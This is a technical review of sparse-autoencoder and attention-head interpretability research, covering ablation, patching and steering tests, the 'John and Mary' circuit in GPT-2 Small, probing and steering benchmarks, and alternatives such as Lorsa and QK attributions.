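A feature can fit its description and recur in every training run without affecting the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked features by how closely their activity was associated with the model's answers. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked one raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after their main analysis, but across four pairs of models and SAEs, features chosen for their estimated effect on the output also had larger ablation effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation.

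### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out whether the model depends on a feature, researchers change its activation and watch the output. An SAE splits an activation into its features, a bias and an error term $\varepsilon$, which is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Changing feature $k$ from $f_k$ to $f_k'$ and leaving everything else alone, including the error, gives

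$$x' = x + (f_k' - f_k)\, d_k$$

In ablation, $f_k'$ is zero or the feature's average value. In patching, it is the feature's value on a different prompt. In steering, the researcher chooses the value freely, or adds a fixed multiple of $d_k$ whether or not the feature is active.

The toy SAE from the start of the report rebuilt $x = (5, 4, 0.5)$ as $2d_1 + 5d_2$, where $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, leaving an error of $(0, 0, 0.5)$. Ablating the first feature gives $(3, 4, 0.5)$. If the feature has a value of 6 on another prompt, patching that value in gives $(9, 4, 0.5)$. Steering by adding $20\,d_1$ gives $(25, 4, 0.5)$.

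Patching works best with two prompts that differ in one respect. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measures the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If copying one feature's value from the plural prompt to the singular one raises this difference, the feature carries information about grammatical number that the model uses.

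According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the texts tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context.

Running the model once per feature is slow when there are thousands of features to test. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect on an output measure $m$ from its gradient:

$$\Delta m \approx (f_k' - f_k)\; d_k \cdot \nabla_x m$$

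One backward pass gives the gradient for every feature, which can be used to estimate the effect of ablating each one. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this estimate had the right sign for 91–97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most parts of Pythia-70M but too low in the earliest layers, where they averaged the gradient over ten points between the original activation and its replacement.

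### Why the error term matters

If a researcher ablates a feature and passes on only the edited reconstruction, the model in the toy case receives $(3, 4, 0)$ instead of $(3, 4, 0.5)$, and any change in its output could come from the missing 0.5. In real SAEs, omitting the error can easily do more damage than removing a single feature. The researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the error in place, or by leaving it out of both runs and comparing the model's outputs with the edited and unedited reconstructions.

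An SAE's reconstruction error may also contain something the model uses. Marks and colleagues ablated these errors alongside the features of SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of Pythia-70M. The errors made up 1–15% of the activations' variance. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance at choosing between singular and plural verbs, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, but removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. This doesn't show that the attention SAEs were better, because the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, while an attention output adds the result of only one layer.

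Keeping the error term has a drawback too, because the test can slightly underestimate how much the model depends on a feature. If an L1 penalty has shrunk the feature's activation from 5 to 4.5, ablation removes only 4.5 and leaves the other 0.5 in the error term.

### How the tests can mislead

Ablation can fail to show that the model uses a feature. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, gives two reasons. Other features may carry the same information, or the model may recover it from another token, where different features carry it. The study therefore relies on steering in both directions instead.

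Steering more often errs the other way. Suppose a feature never exceeds 8 on ordinary text and a researcher sets it to 80. Later layers receive an input unlike anything in their training, and the output may show how they handle strange inputs rather than how they normally use the feature. Ablation can also create unnatural activations, for example by removing the Arabic feature while every other sign of Arabic text remains. Patching uses a value that does occur, but may combine it with others that never occur alongside it.

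Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Suppose the third number is zero in every activation we observe. The model's output might rise, fall or stay the same when that number grows, and our observations would be identical in all three cases. Nothing computed from them can therefore predict the effect of an edit in that direction. In their data, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the space that the observed activations span. But they compared groups of at most eleven prompts, which span at most ten dimensions. Almost any direction would have fallen outside that space, so the result reflects the small samples more than how unnatural steering is.

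A simple precaution is to compare each edit with edits of the same size along random directions or other active features. If they all do similar damage, the result is weak evidence about the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) applies a related check to small artificial networks, dividing the drop in the targeted output by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the edit did general damage. A test can also fail for technical reasons. In the same study, one learned direction pointed the opposite way from the true feature, so steering pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU cut it off, and the measured effect was exactly 0.

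### Finishing "John and Mary"

The best example of a causal test on attention features comes from Kissane and colleagues. GPT-2 Small has to finish a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

An earlier study had identified the heads involved. At the second "John", induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that the name is a repeat. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John" and therefore copy "Mary". The early heads also pass on some information about the position of the first "John", but the study did not determine what it was.

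Kissane and colleagues first checked whether their SAEs, which read the concatenated head outputs, were good enough for this task. Replacing the activations of any one layer from 1 to 6 with the SAE's reconstruction left the logit difference about the same. The reconstructions for layers 0, 7 and 8 reduced it noticeably. Those for the last three layers increased it but also changed the model's other predictions a lot, so they probably broke something. The researchers could therefore study only the early part of the process.

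They then examined layer 5, which contains induction heads, at the second "John". Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt. The researchers set each to zero in turn, keeping the error term, and only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Removing the error term had a minor effect by comparison. Two of the three mattered most when the repeated name had come first, as in "John and Mary … John", and the third when it had come second, as in "Mary and John … John". The same three stood out when the researchers removed features only from the information that the heads in layers 7 and 8 carry forward.

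The dashboards suggested that all three features were active on repeated tokens and depended on an earlier "and". The first two seemed to mean "this token appeared earlier, just before *and*", and the third "this token appeared earlier, just after *and*". Layers 3 and 6 had similar features, which were the most important in their layers. The researchers therefore hypothesized that the position signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and", rather than where the name was in the sentence or how far back it was.

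They tested the hypothesis without an SAE. They ran the model on a changed prompt, copied the complete attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John", and pasted them into the run on the original prompt. If the change to the prompt leaves the signal intact, the model should still answer well.

One version made three changes at once. It replaced the names with random ones, added filler such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and added more filler between the two mentions of the repeated name. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". A second version changed only the word "and" to "alongside". The researchers measured how much of the two layers' contribution survived:

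$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{zeroed}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{intact}} - \text{LD}_{\text{zeroed}}}$$

Here LD is the average logit difference, and "zeroed" means both layers' outputs at that position are set to zero. The version with three changes kept 93%, and the version with "alongside" 43%. These percentages are not shares of correct answers. If the logit difference were 4 for the intact model and 2 with the outputs zeroed, keeping 43% would mean a difference of 2.86, and the model would still clearly prefer "Mary".

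### What the test settles and what it leaves open

The 93% shows that the signal from these two layers hardly depends on the particular names, their absolute positions or the distance between them. It doesn't show that the signal depends on "and", because the three changes also kept the order of the names, and the model might register only that the repeated name came first. The second version tests this explanation, since "alongside" leaves the order unchanged. If order were the whole signal, the share kept should have stayed near 100%.

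Order might still explain part of the remaining 43%. The model may also treat "alongside" as a weaker kind of "and". The results for other replacements partly fit this idea. "Plus" kept 68% and "with" 47%, but a comma kept only about 35% and "including" 29%. The layer 3 feature responds to "or" as well as "and". The signal may therefore be about names joined in a pair, with "and" as the clearest case.

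The experiment supports the hypothesis much more strongly than it supports the three features. It patched whole layers, so the result would have been the same without the SAE, or with an SAE that divided the same information among ten features. The evidence for the individual features comes from the ablations, which show that the three directions matter on these prompts. Nobody has shown that they carry the whole signal or that the model uses each of them as a unit. A more direct test would copy only the values of these three features from the "alongside" prompt into the original run. If they carry the whole signal, the logit difference should fall about as far as it did when the whole layers were patched.

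Kissane and colleagues learned more about how later layers use the features by examining one route, from layer 5 through a head in layer 8 to the attention scores of a name-mover head in layer 9. They used features from residual-stream SAEs on the receiving side. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in those scores over 100 prompts, while all the combinations involving an error term explained about 15%. The pairs raised attention to the second name, "Mary", in "John and Mary … John" and lowered attention to the second name, "John", in "Mary and John … John". Both effects lead to the right answer, but earlier work had described only the lowered attention to the repeated name.

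### Do features detect concepts better than probes?

The "John and Mary" case shows that features can lead researchers to a correct hypothesis. Another test of their value is whether they outperform simpler tools at a practical task. The most common comparison is with a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept, which doesn't need an SAE.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. To imitate a practitioner, they chose the best method for each task using validation data, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on new data. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks,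 and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't help when data was scarce or unbalanced. Ordinary probes did better than SAE probes when training data was mislabelled, and on most of eight datasets where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that SAEs often looked promising until the researchers tried harder to find a strong alternative.

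Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks absent from the training data. They also used the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in its chat version. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the new tricks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data but did worse than the linear probe on the new tricks, though the team had expected it to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

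The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this work and other negative results. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's wider move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards methods it can check against concrete tasks.

The team did find SAEs useful for inspecting data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such clues from the data also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates the SAE's value. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe is most active.

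### Do features steer better than simpler methods?

Steering is a closer test of whether the model uses a feature, because it measures an effect on the output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and tried to make Gemma 2 models write about them. A language model graded each response from 0 to 2 on the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept gets 0. The benchmark also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text. These are averages over two residual-stream layers in each of two models:

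| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest steering vectors, is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It beat the SAE at steering, though both were far behind prompting. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but not steering, so the feature that best detects a concept is often not the one that best steers the model toward it. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the SAEs' poor results to the published feature labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas.

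Later work mostly defends SAEs by choosing features differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each residual-stream feature two scores. The input score measures how well the feature's activity fits the words it promotes, and the output score measures how well its effect on generated text fits those words. Features with high output scores worked much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy.

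Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with topic tags that people had assigned to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They looked for residual-stream features in Gemma 2 9B that were active on posts with a given tag but rarely on other posts, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but overall they still steered less well than prompting.

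This comparison makes the SAEs look somewhat better than they are. The LoRA scores come from the original concepts, and the new concepts seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The best 50 matches are also weak evidence about the average feature, and features picked at random with their published labels did about as badly as before. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. *AxBench* also reports tuning it for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen believed that it had not done so.

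Leaving out the filter based on the output score made only a modest difference, so features selected almost entirely by when they are active did tend to produce the topic in their label. Guo and colleagues' proof shows that activity cannot guarantee an effect, but for common topics it seems to be a fair guide. The steering results are good evidence that those directions affect the model's output, but they don't show that the model uses them at normal strength. The researchers clamped the features to values between 100 and 575 on every token, and they call steering a controlled form of damage. Its effects can also depend on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites studies in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

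### What a failed task says about a feature

Samuel Marks, who led *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disagreed with the DeepMind team's interpretation of its results. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better probes. He said the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, a hypothesis that could be false however good the SAE is. A member of the team replied that the size of the gap still suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts, and that the decision had rested on many other results too.

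Marks is right about what the experiment can show for individual features. A judgement of "harmful intent" might combine a hundred weaker cues, such as violence, secrecy and an odd choice of words. A linear probe can use all hundred, while a probe limited to 20 features has to leave out most of them, even if every feature is real. Smith and colleagues list this among their explanations. They also suggest that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed them, and that it may represent misleading clues just as well as useful ones. Of these explanations, only badly learned or missing concepts would be a fault in the dictionary.

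One of their measurements does suggest that the SAE misses some information. A linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features, scored 0.048 lower on the new tricks than a probe on the original activations. On ordinary test data, the difference was only 0.002. Some information that helps to recognise disguised requests therefore ends up in the error term. The dictionary is incomplete, but the features it contains may still be real.

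Success at a task is also weak evidence that features are real, since partly random SAEs can score nearly as well as trained ones at editing facts. In their best application, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in data where gender predicted the profession perfectly. They then used SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to the job. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 62% to 88%. Marks later acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it looked. He still values the approach because, unlike most other methods, it doesn't need labelled examples that separate gender from profession.

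None of the probing or steering comparisons used SAEs on attention heads, so they provide little direct evidence about induction features or the features in the "John and Mary" case. A probe on the residual stream can detect that a name is repeated, but it can't identify which head supplied the information or which earlier token it came from.

### Training for effects instead of reconstruction

An SAE learns directions that matter to the model only to the extent that they help it rebuild activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trained SAEs directly on their effect on the model's predictions. Their end-to-end method puts the SAE's output into the frozen language model and minimises

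$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $y$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the SAE in place, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The loss no longer requires the SAE to resemble the original activation at all.

The researchers trained these SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. For layer 6, they compared three that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

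| Training objective | L0 | Live features | Increase in the model's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An ordinary SAE therefore needed more than twice as many active features as the end-to-end SAE to have the same effect on predictions. Much of what the ordinary SAE reconstructs apparently has little effect on the output.

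However, an end-to-end SAE can preserve the model's predictions while changing how the model computes them. With the plain version in place, activations in later layers were far from their normal values, so the model was probably computing its answer differently. The plain version's features also differed greatly between random seeds. The third version in the table adds a penalty for errors in all later layers, which largely solved both problems. It also kept most of the gain in sparsity, and its features were at least as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. The plain version's problems show that a feature can strongly affect the output and still misrepresent how the model normally works.

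End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long because every step runs the rest of the language model and sends gradients back through it. Training an ordinary SAE first and then briefly fine-tuning it end-to-end could avoid most of the extra time. Braun and colleagues point out that an ordinary SAE can serve as the starting point for the third version because their features are similar enough. If only the last tenth of training used the slower objective, the total time would rise by 10 to 25%.

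The same objective could be applied to the concatenated head outputs by passing the SAE's reconstruction through $W_O$ and the rest of the model. It would give less weight to whatever later layers don't use, including differences that $W_O$ nearly erases. Braun and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear whether attention SAEs would gain as much. It would also take different evidence to show that the features are real, because an SAE that learns its features from the model's output makes ablation effects no longer independent evidence.

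## Is a feature a better unit of analysis than a whole head?

Researchers studied attention layers one head at a time before they had SAEs, and many still do. A head has its own weights, and anyone with access to the model can switch it off. Finding a feature requires training an SAE, and the feature may turn out to be an artefact. Features are therefore worth finding only if they show something that researchers would miss by studying whole heads.

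### What researchers found by studying whole heads

Researchers usually study a whole head by reading its attention pattern and by ablating or patching its output. Path patching lets the change reach later layers only by certain routes, for example through the MLP layers but not through other heads. This separates the head's own effect from the effects of later heads that depend on it.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from this work, including "induction head" and "name-mover head". To predict "Potter" at the second "Harry", an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has recorded at the first "Potter" that the token before it was "Harry". Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". *HydraHead* (2026) argues that whole heads are fine enough units for complex multi-step computations, citing the original study of the "John and Mary" task,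 which sorted 26 heads of GPT-2 Small into seven classes. It also cites research that found three specialised types of head and removed most of the others with almost no loss of quality.

However, a change in the predictions after ablating a head doesn't show what the head was doing. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once. According to the review, heads also seem to take on more functions as models grow.

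### How many heads have one job?

Kissane and colleagues used features to describe all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They listed the ten features with the highest weight-based share for each head, and one researcher judged from the dashboards whether each set of ten had something in common.

| Judgement | Heads | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
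| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Polysemantic | 118 | 81.9% |

The researchers conclude that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. If the eight heads with one or two odd features also count as single-purpose, the figure falls to 85%.

The researchers confirmed the result for one head without using the SAE. The top features of head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10) suggested that it copies digits and completes web addresses. They wrote artificial texts for each task, such as "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8" and strings that follow "pic.twitter.com/", and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, ablating head 10.2 increased the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer. This is good evidence that the head matters for both tasks, but it covers only one of about 130 heads that they judged to perform several tasks.

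Ten features are a small sample, about half a percent of the roughly 2,000 per head in a dictionary of 24,576. If 90% of a head's features served one job and 10% another, ten features picked at random would all come from the main job 35% of the time. The ten are instead chosen by a ranking that favours features that depend almost entirely on one head, however rarely they are active, and leaves out what the head does together with others. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat ten related features as weak evidence that a head has a single job, but consider one unrelated feature enough to rule that out. They call their count of polysemantic heads a lower bound.

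The count could also be too high, because it depends on how broadly the annotator groups features. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to a topic and promote words that fit it. The annotator labelled the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the researchers say it could also be classed as a general "context" head. By the annotator's stricter standard, an induction head that copies both "board" and "dog" would have two jobs, although researchers usually count induction as one.

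*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice between features and whole heads matters. The team used HeadVis, Anthropic's tool for inspecting attention heads, on two heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied on narrow tasks. One head helps to work out the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it also attends from the second part of a long word to the first ("ability" to "interpret") and from the end of a year to its beginning ("776" to "1"). When the team plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. The head is clearly polysemantic, but even "years" was too broad a description of the third behaviour, because when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for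 1000 to 1986.

A list of features can make a head look more divided than it is, and the other head may be an example. It selects the right answer in multiple-choice questions, and it is also active in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers, with different features for each kind of text. But its queries, keys and outputs formed a single cloud, and its key weights mapped the feature for "correct answer" close to features for other kinds of relevant content, although these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. In each case the head attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one behaviour, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

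Studies without SAEs also provide evidence that some heads have several uses. He and colleagues cite research in which successor heads also handled acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) changed how strongly heads attend between particular kinds of related words, and found that a few heads in EuroLLM, Qwen and Gemma models mattered across different relations, languages and translation problems.

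### Telling two induction heads apart

Features have helped to explain why models often have several induction heads that seem redundant, such as heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 Small. Kissane and colleagues looked at the top ten features of each head and found that those of head 5.1 were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, as in "A B C … A B". They guessed that head 5.1 needs a long match, while head 5.5 mostly works with a single matching token.

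They tested this with the induction score, which is the average attention a head pays to the token that would come next if the earlier passage repeated. On random sequences of repeated tokens, head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 when one token matched and more than 0.7 with longer matches, while head 5.5 scored 0.7 with only one matching token. The researchers then took long matches from ordinary text and replaced the "A" just before the final "B" with a random token, so that only the "B" matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

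Two further checks gave the same result. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token rose sharply with longer matches, while head 5.5's hardly changed. In a random sample of text, most places where head 5.1 attended strongly to a token were long matches, while most of those for head 5.5 were single-token matches.

None of these tests used the SAE. The researchers used its features to decide what to measure, then established the difference with standard measurements on whole heads. Someone who had plotted induction scores against match length could have found the same difference, especially since an earlier study had already described long-match induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model. The conclusion is also about where the two heads attend, and features of their outputs can't explain that. It shows that two apparently redundant heads differ, but not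 why larger models have so many such heads.

### Behaviours that span several heads

According to the attention superposition hypothesis, behaviours are often spread over several heads, which would also make whole heads poor units of analysis. He et al. cite a small artificial example in which two heads implement five separate attention behaviours.

Jermyn and colleagues tested the idea in a real model with multitoken transcoders, which move each feature through its own mixture of heads. If feature $k$ has activation $a_k(j)$ at source token $j$, the amount that reaches token $i$ is

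$$m_k(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h \ell_k^h\, A_{ij}^h \Big)\, a_k(j)$$

Training chooses the weights $\ell_k^h$, called head loadings, for each feature. A decoder then adds up the features at token $i$, each in its own direction, to predict the attention output. Suppose a feature has strength 4 at "board" and loadings of 0.5 for heads A and B. If the heads' attention weights on "board" are 0.9 and 0.5, the mixed weight is 0.7, and the feature arrives with strength 2.8. The mixture also includes a pattern in which every token attends only to itself, so a feature can stay at its original token.

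The transcoders had 100,000 features each. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Another carried negative sentiment and changed sign once the text negated that sentiment. Induction features often had almost identical loadings, mainly on heads already known for induction. Limiting each feature to one head increased the number of active features by a factor of two to four at equal error. It also produced more features that connected seemingly unrelated tokens.

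Jermyn and colleagues call this a moderate update towards attention superposition. That seems right, because a mixture of heads has an advantage even when only one head moves the relevant information. Suppose head A splits its attention equally between a relevant token and the first token of the text, while head B attends only to the first token. Subtracting half of head B's attention pattern from head A's leaves only the relevant token. A feature with these loadings looks cleaner than one tied to head A alone, even though head B moved none of the relevant information.

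Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which He and colleagues developed, instead replaces the attention layer with thousands of small heads, or units. Unit $u$ reads one direction at each source token and writes one direction at the current token:

$$z_i^u = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^u\,(w_v^u \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^u\, w_o^u$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, and only the $K$ units with the largest $z$ contribute at each token. The units are trained to make $\hat{y}$ match the original attention output. A layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads with 64 output dimensions each. Its replacement has about 6,000 units with one output dimension each, and 64 of them are active per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement has about 32,000 units per layer, with 128 active per token.

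Unlike a multitoken transcoder, Lorsa learns its own attention patterns. Its performance drops sharply when its queries and keys are narrower than the original ones. Each group of 64 units shares one set of queries and keys, because giving each unit its own would take about 32 times as many weights in Pythia-160M. The Lorsa layer therefore has 96 attention patterns, compared with 12 in the original layer, and eight times as many weights. A group is nearly the same as an ordinary head with a limit on how many of its output dimensions are active. The units in a group often but not always have related functions, and He and colleagues consider the sharing a significant limitation.

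The paper measures how far behaviours spread by counting how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M. The main text reports that about 25% of units span several heads, but the appendix gives a higher figure, with about half of the units coming mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The 90% threshold is strict, so a unit that draws 88% from one head and 12% from another counts as spread over two.

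Some of the spread may be duplication. A unit that predicts repetitions of "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which both perform induction, so each head might do the whole job instead of part of it. He and colleagues also fixed the units' queries and keys at the original heads' values, which in effect ties each unit to one head's attention pattern. The share of variance that Lorsa left unexplained rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%. This effect looks smaller than in Jermyn and colleagues' experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable, since He and colleagues measured the extra error at equal sparsity and Jermyn and colleagues measured the extra features at equal error.

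Further evidence comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that the parts of attention layers are interpretable and usually span several heads. However, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposed the weights behind GPT-2's "John and Mary" behaviour and largely confirmed the roles researchers had assigned to whole heads, including a duplicate-token head and a name-mover head. Behaviours clearly can span heads, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many do. Induction often depends mainly on one head, as with the "board" feature, and He and colleagues leave open why this is true of some behaviours and not others.

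Lorsa can also reveal steps that analyzing a whole head would miss. On the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three units carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active when the number is between 27 and 43, one when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and one when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three other units identify 62 in the same way. However, most of Lorsa's units are inactive, as is also true of attention SAEs. Lorsa also makes its largest errors in much the same places as SAEs do, so switching methods doesn't recover everything that SAEs miss.

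### What attention features leave out

Attention features don't explain why heads attended where they did, and in a multiple-choice question that choice is most of the task.

Jermyn and colleagues also found attention features less helpful than they expected for tracing computations. They added these features to attribution graphs, which show how features on a prompt contribute to one another and to the prediction. The original graphs used only features from MLP layers and combined all the routes information could take through the attention heads. Attention features showed the layer and token at which each step took place, but many resembled features already in the graph or ones a reader could have guessed. The team found them "moderately useful" and generally prefers multitoken transcoders, which show the source token as well as the destination, though SAEs are easier to train because they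 need only one token position at a time instead of whole texts.

Multitoken transcoders don't explain attention either, since they take the attention patterns from the model. The remaining methods try to explain the patterns themselves.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at the current token, $x_q$, and at the source token, $x_s$. If an SAE splits both into features, the score splits into pairs:

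$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\,(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are feature activations at the two tokens, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls these terms QK attributions. If $f_i = 3$, $g_j = 2$ and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. This multiplies the source token's attention relative to every other token by $e^3$, or about 20. The features come from SAEs on the residual stream, not on attention outputs. Kissane and colleagues had earlier used the same idea to explain one route in the "John and Mary" task.

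Kamath and colleagues applied QK attribution to Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The earlier attribution graph showed only that features at "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". The QK attributions showed that the relevant heads give higher scores to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from the attention calculation, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

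They had to change 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the change. If so, a head can look unimportant when ablated alone because other heads compensate for its loss.

Explaining another case required both heads and features. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" fed into both answers, but different heads carried them. Yellow together with "banana" raised the attention scores of one group, which the researchers call concordance heads, and lowered those of another, the discordance heads. Red did the reverse. In the "yellow" prompt, weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer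 to "No". The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

Luger and colleagues give an example where attention patterns alone would be baffling. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended strongly from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The largest QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. This fits a pattern the team had found with artificial sentences listing five cities, four in one country and one elsewhere. In 98% of 185 such sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. They say this is only part of what the head does, since many of its examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit.

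QK attributions explain a token's attention score, but how much attention the token receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token can receive most of the attention because its own score is high or because all the others are low, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that keep the others low. Faults in the SAE also affect the method. On a multiple-choice prompt, Kamath and colleagues could not trace where the "correct answer" features came from because the SAE's error terms obscured the path.

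Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a public version for Qwen3-1.7B. It combines Lorsa units with transcoders for the MLP layers and lists the pairs of features that contribute most to each unit's attention.

### Singular vectors

It may be possible to find the directions that matter to a head without training an SAE at all. Singular value decomposition writes a head's combined query-key matrix as a sum of simple parts, so the attention score becomes

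$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_m \sigma_m\,(x_q \cdot u_m)(v_m \cdot x_s)$$

The vectors $u_m$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_m$. Each part adds to the score only if the current token contains $u_m$ and the source token contains $v_m$. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask when these vectors match the features that a head responds to. (Here "feature" means a property that the model represents.)

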